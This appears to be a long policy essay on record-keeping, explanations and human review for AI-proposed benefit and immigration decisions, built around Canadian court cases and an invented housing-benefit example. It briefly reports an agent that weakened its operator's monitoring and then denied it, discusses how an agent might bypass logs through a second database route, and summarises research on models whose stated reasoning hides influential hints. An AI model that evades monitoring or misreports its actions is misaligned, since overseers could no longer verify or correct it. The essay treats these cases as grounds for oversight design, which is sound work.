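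The spreadsheet also contains risk indicators, which alert officers to trends the department has detected, and working notes, which are the officer's own reminders and which a user manual compares to a "post-it note". The officer's decision, final notes and refusal letter go into the main case system, and a witness for the department told parliament that the department does not delete these records (testimony on openparliament.ca). The working notes are stored only in the spreadsheet, so they are lost when it is deleted.

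Chinook is a useful precedent for AI-proposed decisions, even though the department says it contains no AI and makes no recommendations. It is useful because it affected what an officer saw, and nobody could later reproduce that screen.

### How the courts reviewed the refusals

Canadian courts review these refusals under the standard in *Canada v. Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court judgment. A decision must rest on a coherent chain of reasoning and be justified by the facts and the law. The court starts from the official's reasons and checks whether they "add up". It does not normally reweigh the evidence. The applicant must show that the decision was unreasonable.

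In *Haghshenas v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2023) applied this standard to a man who wanted a work permit to start a lift installation business. The officer had doubted his business plan, which projected first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients. The applicant objected that the decision was based on AI, by which he meant Chinook. Justice Brown replied that an officer had made the decision and that its reasonableness would determine the outcome, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He said that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance". He added that applicants who want the officer's working file must ask for it.

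In Fatemah Mehrara's case, a court had to decide what happens when the records a person would ask for no longer exist. Mehrara had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and wanted to study management in Canada so that she could run one again. The officer refused her a study permit, partly because the officer could not see how the course followed from her career. Mehrara argued that the court could not review the refusal properly without the working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet.

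The Federal Court (2024) overturned the refusal but rejected this argument. Justice Battista found, from the plan and the officer's reasons alone, that she had not explained why she preferred her own conclusion to the evidence in a detailed study plan. He held that an officer's passing thoughts are at most marginally relevant, and that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read them all. The main case system showed that Mehrara's file had no risk indicator. Justice Battista also kept the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence, which Mehrara had asked him to drop for cases processed with Chinook.

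The result was fair to Mehrara, but the court decides which documents are relevant by looking at the error the applicant alleges, and an applicant can't allege an error in material she has never seen. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* summarises another ruling, in which the court dismissed objections to Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence". Applicants can offer little more than speculation when the department deletes the evidence the same day.

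Mehrara also won because the officer's reasons were poor. A language model could have written a refusal that discussed her business, her degree and the pandemic in fluent detail. If the real cause of the refusal had been a misread document or a faulty risk indicator, a court that only compared those reasons with her evidence might have found nothing wrong.

Battista saw part of this problem when he warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the record could be incomplete in a future case, particularly one with a risk indicator. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how government technology works, and recommends freedom of information requests and new legislation instead. A request can't recover a deleted spreadsheet either, so legislation is the better option. It would have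 to require authorities to create and keep the record before anyone knows which cases will be disputed.

### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada already has a detailed policy on such systems, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It took effect in 2019 and covers systems that federal departments developed or bought after April 2020, whether or not a human signs the decision. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that recommends a result, summarises a file or merely presents information to an officer. The directive therefore covers an agent that only gathers documents, whereas in the EU the supplier of such an agent might claim the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks.

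The guide excludes software that only automates calculations or applies a clear legal condition, such as a minimum age. The exclusion is sensible for software that adds up published prices, but a department could try to describe Robodebt's averaging as a calculation too. The directive also covers only about 97 federal institutions, not including the tax agency.

Before using a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire that places it on one of four impact levels. The latest revision of the directive followed a review in which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed these requirements:

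| | Level I | Level II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate, probably reversible | High or very high, hard or impossible to reverse |
| Explanation | General description on a website | Also an individual explanation with every refusal | Same as level II |
| Final decision | System may decide, but humans can override it | Same as level I | A human must decide, after reviewing the system's result |
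| Recourse | Department must tell people how to challenge the decision | Same | Same |

Under the proposals, departments would also have to provide recourse that is timely, effective and easy to access, and record complaints and human overrides. The explanation of a refusal would have to include the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the revised directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for managing AI risks in Canada.

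The level matters because a human has to make the final decision only at levels III and IV. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a benefits system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. With enough safeguards, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II, so a human no longer has to make the final decision. Under the tool's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring one, so not knowing about a risk can also lower the level.

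The directive requires departments to document the decisions their systems make and to keep data traceable, and the questionnaire also includes questions about audit trails. But the directive does not specify what the record of one person's case must contain, and that record has to contain more when an agent prepares the case.

### What changes with an agent

Chinook displayed the same columns for every applicant, whereas an agent chooses which databases to query, for which dates, and when to stop. Two claimants with the same circumstances may therefore end up with different evidence in their files, and neither file will show what the agent could have found but didn't look for.

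An agent may also pass part of the work to other agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They propose a registry that ties every agent to a legal person, which would help most when agents from different organisations work together. A benefits authority is already responsible for its own decisions, but its record must still show which agent did what, on whose instruction, and what it sent back. Otherwise, if an agent misreads a document, its mistake will appear in the file as a fact.

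The same agent may give a different answer when run again on the same file. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random. Operators can turn off this randomness, but small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can still change a word, and an early change can lead to a different search. If an agent proposes a cut with probability *p* each time it runs on a file, two runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 70%, they will disagree 42% of the time.

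A single rerun is therefore weak evidence. To find out whether the result depended on chance, a reviewer should run the agent many times on the stored inputs rather than the current databases, which may have changed since the decision. If the agent proposes the cut in 14 of 20 runs, the claimant has a good argument that the authority treated her arbitrarily. If it proposes the cut every time, the result is stable but may still be wrong.

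Even that becomes impossible if the model no longer exists. Companies that offer models over the internet regularly withdraw old versions, and a dispute can outlast the version it concerns. Robodebt, for example, reached back about five years. Testing the replacement model on the same file does not reliably show what the old one would have done. The directive's 2023 text requires suppliers to give the department every released version of their software for safekeeping, but a company that only rents out access to a model is unlikely to hand it over. An authority can negotiate continued access until the last appeal deadline has passed, or use a model it can store and run itself. Both options cost money and can fail, so the record should also let a reviewer follow what happened without running the model.

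### The fields of the record

The record of an AI-proposed decision should contain the evidence a claimant may need to prove their case. Each field below supplies the evidence for at least one ground of appeal.

| Field | Ground of appeal it serves |
|---|---|
| Evidence the agent retrieved | A finding has no evidence behind it, or the agent misread the evidence |
| Evidence it sought but did not find, with the search terms and dates | The authority did not make reasonable inquiries |
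| Source and time of each item | The data was wrong, out of date or about somebody else |
| Text and version of the rule | The authority applied the wrong law |
| Version of the model and its instructions | An unlawful or faulty instruction affected this case and others |
| Each tool call and its result, including work passed to other agents | The authority overlooked relevant evidence or relied on something irrelevant |
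| Alternatives the agent considered | The authority ignored another explanation or a milder lawful outcome |
| The draft as the agent proposed it | The authority later replaced its original reasons |
| What the official saw and changed, and how long it took | The official did not really make the decision |

A *tool call* is a request that the agent sends to other software, for instance to search a database or open a document.

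Ordinary files seldom contain failed searches, because an official who looks for a letter and doesn't find it has nothing to put in the file. When an AI agent does the searching, its failed searches are often the best evidence of a mistake. For example, a finding of "no record of a complaint" is weak if the agent searched the wrong month. In Britain, a claimant could use the log entry for that search to argue that the authority breached its *Tameside* duty to inquire.

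Recording the version of the instructions mainly helps people other than the claimant. If one claimant shows that an instruction was wrong, the authority can use the version number to find every decision made under it. Robodebt's administrators had never tagged their cases and later had to search for them by hand. The record also needs the full text of the instructions and rules, since a version number is useless without it. Such a record goes further than the Dutch AERIUS duty to disclose the choices and data behind a calculation, because it links the general method to one person's case.

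The last field would have settled a dispute in Mehrara's case. She claimed that Chinook had taken over the officer's judgement, and she estimated how little time the officer had had to read her file. The court dismissed the estimate because it rested on untested assumptions. No estimate would have been needed if a log had recorded when the officer opened the file, which documents she viewed and when she decided. An approval within four seconds shows that an official could not have read a ten-page file, though a longer time on screen doesn't prove that she was paying attention.

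### A housing benefit cut and its log

In this invented example, Joan Pryce earns 900 pounds a month and receives 600 pounds of housing benefit. The benefit falls by 65 pence for every pound of monthly income above 900. Under regulation 12, regular payments from other people count as income, but under regulation 14, loan repayments do not.

On 12 January 2026 Joan lent her sister Beth 2,400 pounds to buy a car. Beth began repaying 400 pounds a month on 1 April. For her yearly review, Joan sent the authority her bank statements from January to June. An agent examined her claim on 6 July and proposed treating Beth's payments as income. Her benefit would fall by 0.65 × 400 = 260 pounds a month, to 340 pounds. The log reads:

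| Line | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Start yearly review; model release 4.1, instructions version 12 | Claim of J. Pryce opened |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Fetch benefit regulations in force on 6 July | Regulations 12 and 14 retrieved in full |
| 3 | 09:14:09 | Query wage database, April to June | £900 a month; database updated 3 July |
| 4 | 09:14:15 | List documents on file | Bank statements, January to June, from claimant on 1 July |
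| 5 | 09:14:21 | Send April to June statements to document-reading agent (instructions version 12: "use latest three months") | £400 from B. Pryce on 1 April, 1 May and 1 June; no reference |
| 6 | 09:14:40 | Search for payments to B. Pryce, 1 April to 30 June | None found |
| 7 | 09:14:44 | Agent's stated alternatives: income; loan repayment; ask claimant | Income chosen; "no evidence of a loan" |
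| 8 | 09:14:52 | Draft decision and reasons | Benefit £340 from 1 August, down from £600 |
| 9 | 11:32:10 | Official opens draft and summary | Bank statements not opened |
| 10 | 11:33:20 | Official approves | No changes; 70 seconds after opening |

Line 6 shows the error. The agent looked for a loan only between April and June, although Joan had made the loan in January. The search result was correct for those three months, but the agent treated it as evidence that there had never been a loan. Line 4 shows that the authority already had the January statement, which contains the transfer of 2,400 pounds to Beth.

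If the authority had kept only the decision and its final reasons, Joan would have a letter saying there was "no evidence of a loan". She could send the January statement again if she guessed that the authority had not read it. With the log, her adviser can point to a document the authority already holds and to the search that missed it.

The log also shows that the agent had the right regulations, the correct wage and the right person's bank account, so none of these caused the mistake. Running the agent again would probably not help, because line 5 shows that the three-month limit came from the instructions. The agent could make the same mistake in 20 out of 20 runs, and for anyone else who had lent money before the three-month period began.

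### Who should keep the log

Something other than the agent should log the agent's work, and the agent should not be able to edit that log. If the agent misreads a statement, its own account of the work may repeat the misreading, and it may also leave out a failed search. The agent may also give a false account of its conduct. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring and then denied doing so.

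Separate software should therefore record the agent's actions. Every query to a database or document store can pass through a program that forwards it and stores both the query and the answer where the agent cannot change them. In Joan's log, that program would write lines 1 to 6 and capture the draft in line 8, while the official's case system would write lines 9 and 10. Only the agent can supply the alternatives in line 7, so the log labels them as the agent's own statement. A reviewer should give that line less weight than the others, because the agent may have listed alternatives that had no influence on the result.

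The authority may also have reasons to change a log. Dutch officials gave courts incomplete files in the childcare cases, and an agent had nothing to do with it. One protection is a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. The code for each line can include the code for the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new line, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous code and *H* is the function that calculates the new code. If someone later changed the dates in line 6, the codes for lines 6 to 10 would no longer match. The authority could recalculate them all to hide the change, so it should send the latest code to an outside body, such as an auditor or the tribunal, at the end of each day. That body receives only the code, so it learns nothing about Joan.

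This shows whether anyone changed the log after that day's code was sent off-site, but not whether the log was complete to begin with. An agent with a second route to the database could make searches that never appear in the log, so an auditor should also compare the log with the database's own list of queries.

### Privacy, volume, secrecy and gaming

A detailed log creates a new collection of sensitive data. Joan's contains her wages, her bank transactions and her sister's name. Deleting the Chinook spreadsheets every day reduces what a thief could steal. But most of the data in Joan's log is already in the authority's files, and the log can refer to a stored document instead of copying it, provided the authority keeps the document for as long as the log. The authority can also limit access to Joan, her adviser, the reviewers and auditors, and delete the log once the time for appeals has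 passed. A log can also protect privacy, since it would show if an agent had searched Beth's bank account without permission.

Brown and Battista both worried about volume. Brown described some working files as "extensive and voluminous", and Battista feared that notes would swamp the courts. Storage is a minor problem. If each log takes up 200 kilobytes, a million decisions a year need 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary computer. Reading the logs is harder, but few people appeal, and a reviewer can start with the lines behind the disputed finding, which are lines 4 to 7 in Joan's case.

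Battista's objection to reading an official's passing thoughts is also weaker here. Courts usually protect officials' private deliberations, and Administrative Law Matters treats his ruling as part of that tradition. Officials may think less freely if they expect a lawyer to read every note. An AI agent's database searches don't need that protection. The record should show which documents the official opened and what she changed, but it need not include her rough notes.

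Most of the record consists of the authority's own data, rules and instructions, though suppliers may still object that it would expose trade secrets. A reviewer can learn a great deal from it without seeing the inside of the model, but some disputes will require more, for instance if the supplier has added hidden instructions. The Canadian directive requires the government to retain the right to access and test proprietary systems for an audit or court case, and to let outside experts do so, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. An authority that leaves these rights out of the contract will have to argue about access after someone has appealed.

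The worry about gaming is more serious. Canada's immigration department withholds some details about Chinook under the Access to Information Act, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2024). Joan's log shows that the agent reads only three months of statements, which could help someone else hide older income. The authority can reduce this risk by checking a longer period in some randomly chosen cases. It may also have good grounds to withhold from claimants the signals that select a case for a fraud check. But it should still record those signals and show them to the appeal body, because secrecy hid the Dutch nationality indicator from the parents it affected. It should never withhold the evidence for the finding itself, because Joan can't cheat by learning that the authority mistook her sister's repayments for income.

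## Explanations a person can use to object

An adviser can use the log to find the mistake in Joan Pryce's housing benefit, where an agent counted her sister's loan repayments as income. Most people have no adviser and will never ask for a log. They have only the letter, so it must contain enough for them to notice a mistake.

### Three ways to explain the same cut

The authority could describe how its system works: "Our system compares your bank statements with wage records and applies the benefit regulations." This is accurate, but it is true of every claimant, so Joan can't use it to object. The authority could add that the system reads only the latest three months of statements. A careful reader might then think of a loan made in January, but she would still have to guess that the limit mattered in her case.

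A *counterfactual* states what would have changed the result. Several are true of Joan at once:

- If your wages had been £500 a month, your benefit would have stayed at £600.
- If your sister had not paid you £400 a month, your benefit would have stayed at £600.
- If your sister had been repaying a loan, your benefit would have stayed at £600.

The counterfactual about wages is useless to her, and the one about stopping the payments could lead her to ask her sister not to repay the money. Only the counterfactual about the loan reveals the mistake, but an authority that thought to offer it would probably have already checked for a loan.

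A *justification* connects the facts to the legal rule: "Regulation 12 counts regular payments from other people as income. You received £400 from B. Pryce in April, May and June. We found no evidence of a loan, which regulation 14 would exempt." Joan can now see which finding is false and why it matters. But if the authority leaves out regulation 14, she may conclude that the law is against her, because the payments were real and regular.

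The justification works best here because the error is in a finding about Joan. Idaho's care recipients, whose budgets fell when the state changed its formula, also needed a description of the method.

The 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) made a similar distinction. They separated descriptive explanations, which cover how a system works, from normative ones, which cover the reasons and rules behind it. One expert objected that a description does not show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". The experts also discussed a French welfare agency's fraud detection algorithm from the viewpoint of someone it had flagged, and sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision. Most put the cards about explanation into a single group but spread those about contesting across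 headings such as appeals, rectification and auditing. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and interviewed no claimants as such, so the study is evidence of how experts think about explanations, not of whether explanations work.

### What a counterfactual can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a limit on how much counterfactuals can help someone challenge a decision. Their main example is a lender that predicts whether applicants will repay. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with characteristics *x* repays, and let *τ* be the threshold above which the lender has chosen to lend. A refusal is *normatively contestable* if the applicant would have repaid. It is *epistemically contestable* if *p*(*x*) is above *τ* for her true characteristics, because the lender has then broken its own standard, whether or not she would have repaid.

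A counterfactual can suggest that a model has made a mistake without showing which decision is wrong. In one paper, a model trained on public German credit records refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. Two nearly identical applications should normally get the same answer, so one of these answers is probably wrong, but the applicant can't tell which. The paper calls such a decision *somewhere contestable*, meaning that the model gets some case close to hers wrong.

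A simplified version of the paper's counterexample shows why this is not enough. Suppose each applicant's score is her true chance of repaying, and the lender intends to approve those above 0.5. A badly fitted model instead approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have been approved at 0.26. She rightly suspects an error, but her refusal was correct and the error is in approving applicants at 0.26.

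The paper proves similar limits for two other common techniques. LIME approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum, and Anchors looks for a set of conditions that is enough to determine the result. The proofs are general, but the credit example does not show how often such conflicts occur. It used a deliberately overcomplicated model that classified 68% of test cases correctly, compared with about 70% for approving everybody.

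Freiesleben and colleagues then identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, so they could have ended up with many different models of similar accuracy. If a share *q* of those models would approve an applicant, the chance that a model picked from among them is wrong about her is at least

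min(*q*, 1 − *q*).

When models disagree about whether to approve someone, at least the smaller group must be wrong. If 6 of 20 models would approve Joan and 14 would refuse her, the chance of error is at least 30%. Agreement between the models doesn't prove that they are right. The instruction to read three months of statements could lead every model to the same wrong result in Joan's case, and the formula would then give a minimum chance of error of zero.

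Incorrect data is another ground for objecting. If the applicant proves that the lender recorded her details wrongly and that the model would approve her with the right ones, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. The paper therefore recommends showing people the data used about them and letting them try other values. The remaining ground is *overruling evidence*, which is evidence the system didn't use. For example, a student whose work a detection program flags as cheating might produce her earlier drafts.

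These last two grounds matter most in benefit cases. A bank statement can settle whether Joan lent her sister money, because that is a fact about the past, whereas nobody can yet observe whether a borrower will repay. The paper also assumes that both sides want the right answer, though it acknowledges that many real disputes are more adversarial. The department that ran Robodebt, for instance, kept using its method even though it had tribunal rulings showing that the method was unlawful.

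### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactuals are enough, after working through different kinds of error. In one example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual that mentioned the ratio would alert her, but the bank could give her an equally true one that left it out. It would be simpler to show Aisha the recorded figures and ask her to confirm them. Joan's mistake would also have come to light if the authority had asked her what the £400 was for before deciding.

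Some errors take expertise to recognise. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The statement "if you were not vegan, the prediction would be different" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see that the usual link between vegan diets and low iron does not apply to him.

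A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out this kind of discrimination, somebody has to test every combination of changes to her protected characteristics. With *n* characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An organisation that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones.

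Huang and Grote therefore propose that people ask the model their own "what if" questions, with help from a caseworker who knows the system and the law. The number of questions must be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data about others. They accept that caseworkers cost money but don't say how much spending is reasonable. With an AI agent, each question would require running it again on an altered case file, probably several times because its answers can vary by chance. Tribunals and specialist advisers could use such access well, but for most claimants a letter containing the right facts would be cheaper and more useful.

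### A true reason that is not the only one

A letter can state a true reason and still mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for American public housing. The family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either one alone made them ineligible. A language model asked to explain the refusal mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, the authority would have refused them again because of the home.

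Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations that 20 language models gave for refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food aid, public housing and student aid. A computer could calculate exactly which changes would reverse each refusal. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, no change to what the explanation mentioned would have reversed the refusal. When several reasons applied, the five most advanced models gave a usable explanation in 92 to 99% of cases, and the weakest model did so in 23%. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct detected the failure no better than chance, but a strong model did detect it when asked whether acting on the explanation would reverse the refusal.

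These rates do not predict what happens to real applicants, because Arunkumar sampled from all possible combinations of facts, however rare. The standard prompt also asked for only two to four sentences, and results improved when the prompt asked for every rule that applied.

The study measured recourse, but the same logic applies to challenging a decision. If a refusal rests on two independent grounds and the letter lists only one, the recipient can disprove that ground and still lose. The letter therefore has to list every ground that would be sufficient by itself. Otherwise the authority can raise the second ground at the hearing, which the *Chenery* principle is meant to prevent.

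Even a complete explanation can make people less alert to mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 online workers check factual claims using a language model's explanations or a search engine. The workers were faster with the explanations and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Joan is better placed than those workers because she knows about the loan. She would be more easily misled by a confident misstatement of the law, because she has no independent way to check it.

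### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

When a language model drafts the letter, the text can meet every requirement for a statement of reasons without naming the factors that produced the result. A *faithful explanation* names those factors. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. "We found no evidence of a loan" is incomplete because it omits the three-month limit on the search. "We considered all your bank statements" would be unsound because the January statement did not influence the result.

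Researchers often measure faithfulness by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical design:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
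4. They check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports a well-known test of this kind by the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and both are old by the standards of late 2026.

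Later work complicates these figures. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several earlier studies. One found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. Another found that stated reasoning is often unfaithful even when nobody has planted a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so counting mentions may overstate how often reasoning is unfaithful. Its experiments used small models, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to the large ones an authority would probably use.

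*Thought Branches* (2025) looks for a hint's influence directly, by restarting a model many times from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers it reaches. This can show whether the hint changes one particular step or slightly biases the whole text. A hint can change how often a model gives each answer even if the model's reasoning never mentions the hint.

The same method can be applied to benefit decisions, though the percentages can't, because benefit decisions differ a great deal from exam questions with planted hints. Suppose Joan's file contained an old fraud warning that later proved unfounded. The authority could run the agent 20 times on the stored file with the warning and 20 times without it. If the agent proposed the cut in 18 runs with the warning and 8 without, and its reasons never mentioned the warning, Joan would have good evidence that the letter omitted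 something important. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, suggests a similar test for discrimination, in which an authority changes a German name on a building application to an Arabic one and compares the results.

### Can an official adopt reasons she did not write?

Pesch, a German law professor, argues that if nobody is meaningfully involved in a decision, a model's text does not fulfil the duty to give reasons, because the reasons in its draft always differ from those for which it produced the draft. For example, a model might correctly refuse a building permit and cite the distance to the neighbouring house, when the applicant's street, not the distance, influenced the refusal. "Always" is too strong, because a reasoning model uses each step it has written as input for the next, so a stated step can contribute to the result. But a reader can't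 tell from the decision letter whether it did, and that is enough to support Pesch's legal conclusion.

Pesch thinks an official who checks the draft adopts its reasons, even without changing a word. How the model arrived at those reasons then no longer matters, because the official can defend them and a court can test them against the law.

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) demands more and treats thinking as a duty that officials cannot delegate. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A heritage statute required the minister to consider what people had written about land sacred to Aboriginal women, but the minister relied on a summary. The court held that he had to know what the submissions said and form his own view. Justice Kiefel wrote, "A mere summary of them cannot suffice for this purpose." By this standard,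 a Nevada referee who reads only the AI's account of an unemployment hearing has not considered the case.

Pasquale allows exceptions. He accepts that a fishing licence or a red-light offence caught on video does not need a reasoned judgment, and that a minister with 700 pages of submissions need not read them all if he considers the core arguments. He also argues that a model merely predicts words and cannot appreciate what a refusal means to someone. This argument is weaker than the one from *Tickner*, because a draft's accuracy does not depend on what produced it. However, *Tickner* interprets a single statute, which gave one person the duty to consider.

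The usual reply is that human officials do much the same. They sign drafts by colleagues, decide quickly and write the reasons afterwards, or give reasons that they later abandon, as the housing officer in *Ermakov* did. Pasquale concedes that rubber-stamping predates automation and that it is hard to establish afterwards whether somebody really thought about a case. Many ordinary decisions would therefore fail a rule that reasons must record the official's actual train of thought.

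The reply is convincing against such a rule, but it does not justify giving reasons that nobody checked. The test is whether the official could have discovered that the stated ground was false and would then have dropped the decision. The official in Joan's case approved the cut 70 seconds after opening a summary, and never opened the bank statements. She could not have adopted the finding that there was no evidence of a loan, because she had not looked at the evidence. If she had read the January statement and missed the transfer, she would have made a mistake, but the reasons would have been her own.

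### Two proposals for testing the reasons

The European lawyers who compare a model's weights to a caseworker's neurons have proposed an "administrative Turing test". In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the administrative version, an official and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official who doesn't know which draft is the AI's picks the more convincing one, then finalises and signs it. The final decision then becomes part of the system's training data. The authority may use AI drafts only if the senior official cannot readily distinguish them from human ones.

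This test would catch clumsy or evasive reasons, and regular human drafts would help keep the system up to date with changes such as newly recognised illnesses. But the test rewards convincing drafts, which language models are good at writing, so the letter cutting Joan's benefit would pass easily. The test would be more useful if the senior official also compared the facts in the two drafts. A human who had read all six statements might mention the loan, and the difference would reveal the three-month limit.

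Drafting every case twice would also remove most of the savings, so an authority would have to use a sample. If it decided 100,000 cases a year and drafted 5% of them twice, it would compare 5,000 pairs. A fault that affected one case in 200 would appear in about 25 of them. Under the proposal, recipients also may not know whether a person or a machine drafted their decision, which would deprive them of a reason to ask what the machine did.

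Szot (2025), in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, proposes a minimum standard of "algorithmic justification" for Poland. A 2023 national audit had found that the government bodies it examined lacked full technical documentation for their algorithms and ways to verify that they worked correctly. An authority that relies on a high-risk system would have to add an "Algorithm Card" to the case file, listing the system's purpose, input data, general logic, version and error rate. A checklist would set out what the authority must tell the person and the court before and after the decision.

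Szot also wants the authority to have to prove that the system was suitable, reliable and lawful. Courts would treat a missing card as a serious procedural flaw. This is the strongest part of the proposal, because an authority that kept poor documentation would lose cases over it. Szot says that at present the person affected has to prove a fault in a system she cannot examine.

But the card would be the same for everybody. An entry such as "reads the latest three months of statements" would help Joan, but she could not tell from an error rate of 5% whether her own case was one of the errors, so she would still need a letter about it.

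### A bad notice and a better one

The authority might send Joan this:

> Your housing benefit will be £340 a month from 1 August 2026. We assessed your circumstances using information from several sources and automated tools. Your income is above the level for full benefit. If your income falls, you may qualify for a higher amount. You have the right to appeal.

This letter is polite and short, and it follows from what the authority believes. But it does not mention the £400, and its only advice is about recourse. Joan would have to telephone just to find out what she was disputing. A better notice, with an invented deadline, could read:

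> We are reducing your housing benefit from £600 to £340 a month from 1 August 2026. Our only reason is that we counted £400 a month from B. Pryce as income. Your bank statements show £400 from B. Pryce on 1 April, 1 May and 1 June. Regulation 12 counts regular payments from other people as income, but Regulation 14 exempts loan repayments. We found no loan, but we searched only from 1 April to 30 June. Your wages of £900 plus the £400 make £1,300, which is £400 above the limit of £900. We deduct 65p for each pound above the limit, which comes to £260. If B. Pryce is repaying money you lent, this decision is wrong, and a bank statement showing the loan can prove it. If you have already sent us that statement, you only need to tell us the date of the loan. An AI system read your statements, chose what to search for and drafted this decision. Our officer R. Shah approved it from a summary and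 did not open the statements. You can object for free by phone, in writing or through your online account by 6 August 2026. You can also ask for the full record of how we decided.

The most useful part of the explanation is "we searched only from 1 April to 30 June". A model writing freely might leave out this limit, so ordinary software should take the search dates, amounts and regulation numbers directly from the log. The model can then put these details into plain language, and the software can check that none has changed. Arunkumar similarly recommends building explanations from the rules and facts that determined the decision.

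Few authorities would want to send the sentence about R. Shah. They could avoid the embarrassment by having her open the statements before she approves the cut.

Some people might read the notice and invent a loan, but they would need to show a bank transfer from before the payments began. A larger worry is the number of objections. One expert interviewed by Schmude and colleagues predicted that institutions that explained their decisions properly would be "submerged by requests". Another thought that people need explanations partly so that they can recognise an acceptable decision and leave it alone. An authority could test the effect by sending the two kinds of notice to randomly chosen groups and having independent officials re-examine a sample of cases from each. The better notice works if more people with wrong decisions object, and the workload is manageable if objections to correct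 decisions do not rise much.

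## The official who approves the proposal

R. Shah, the invented official in Joan Pryce's case, approved a cut of £260 a month 70 seconds after opening a summary. Whether an approval protects claimants depends on how often the official corrects a wrong proposal and how often she spoils a right one. If a share *e* of proposals is wrong, and she corrects a share *c* of those and spoils a share *f* of the others, the share of wrong decisions after her approval is

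*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. An official who approves every proposal leaves 50 wrong decisions. An official who corrects 20 of them but also changes 30 correct proposals into wrong decisions leaves 60, so claimants would have been better off without the review.

### What people do with wrong advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. People make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, and commission errors when they follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Shah made an omission error, since the summary contained no warning that the agent had searched only three months of bank statements.

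An early test in government was more reassuring. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked 1,509 citizens to make simulated decisions about teachers' jobs. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, though they may have deferred too much to both.

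One of these experiments did find *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A further experiment with 1,345 civil servants found neither pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

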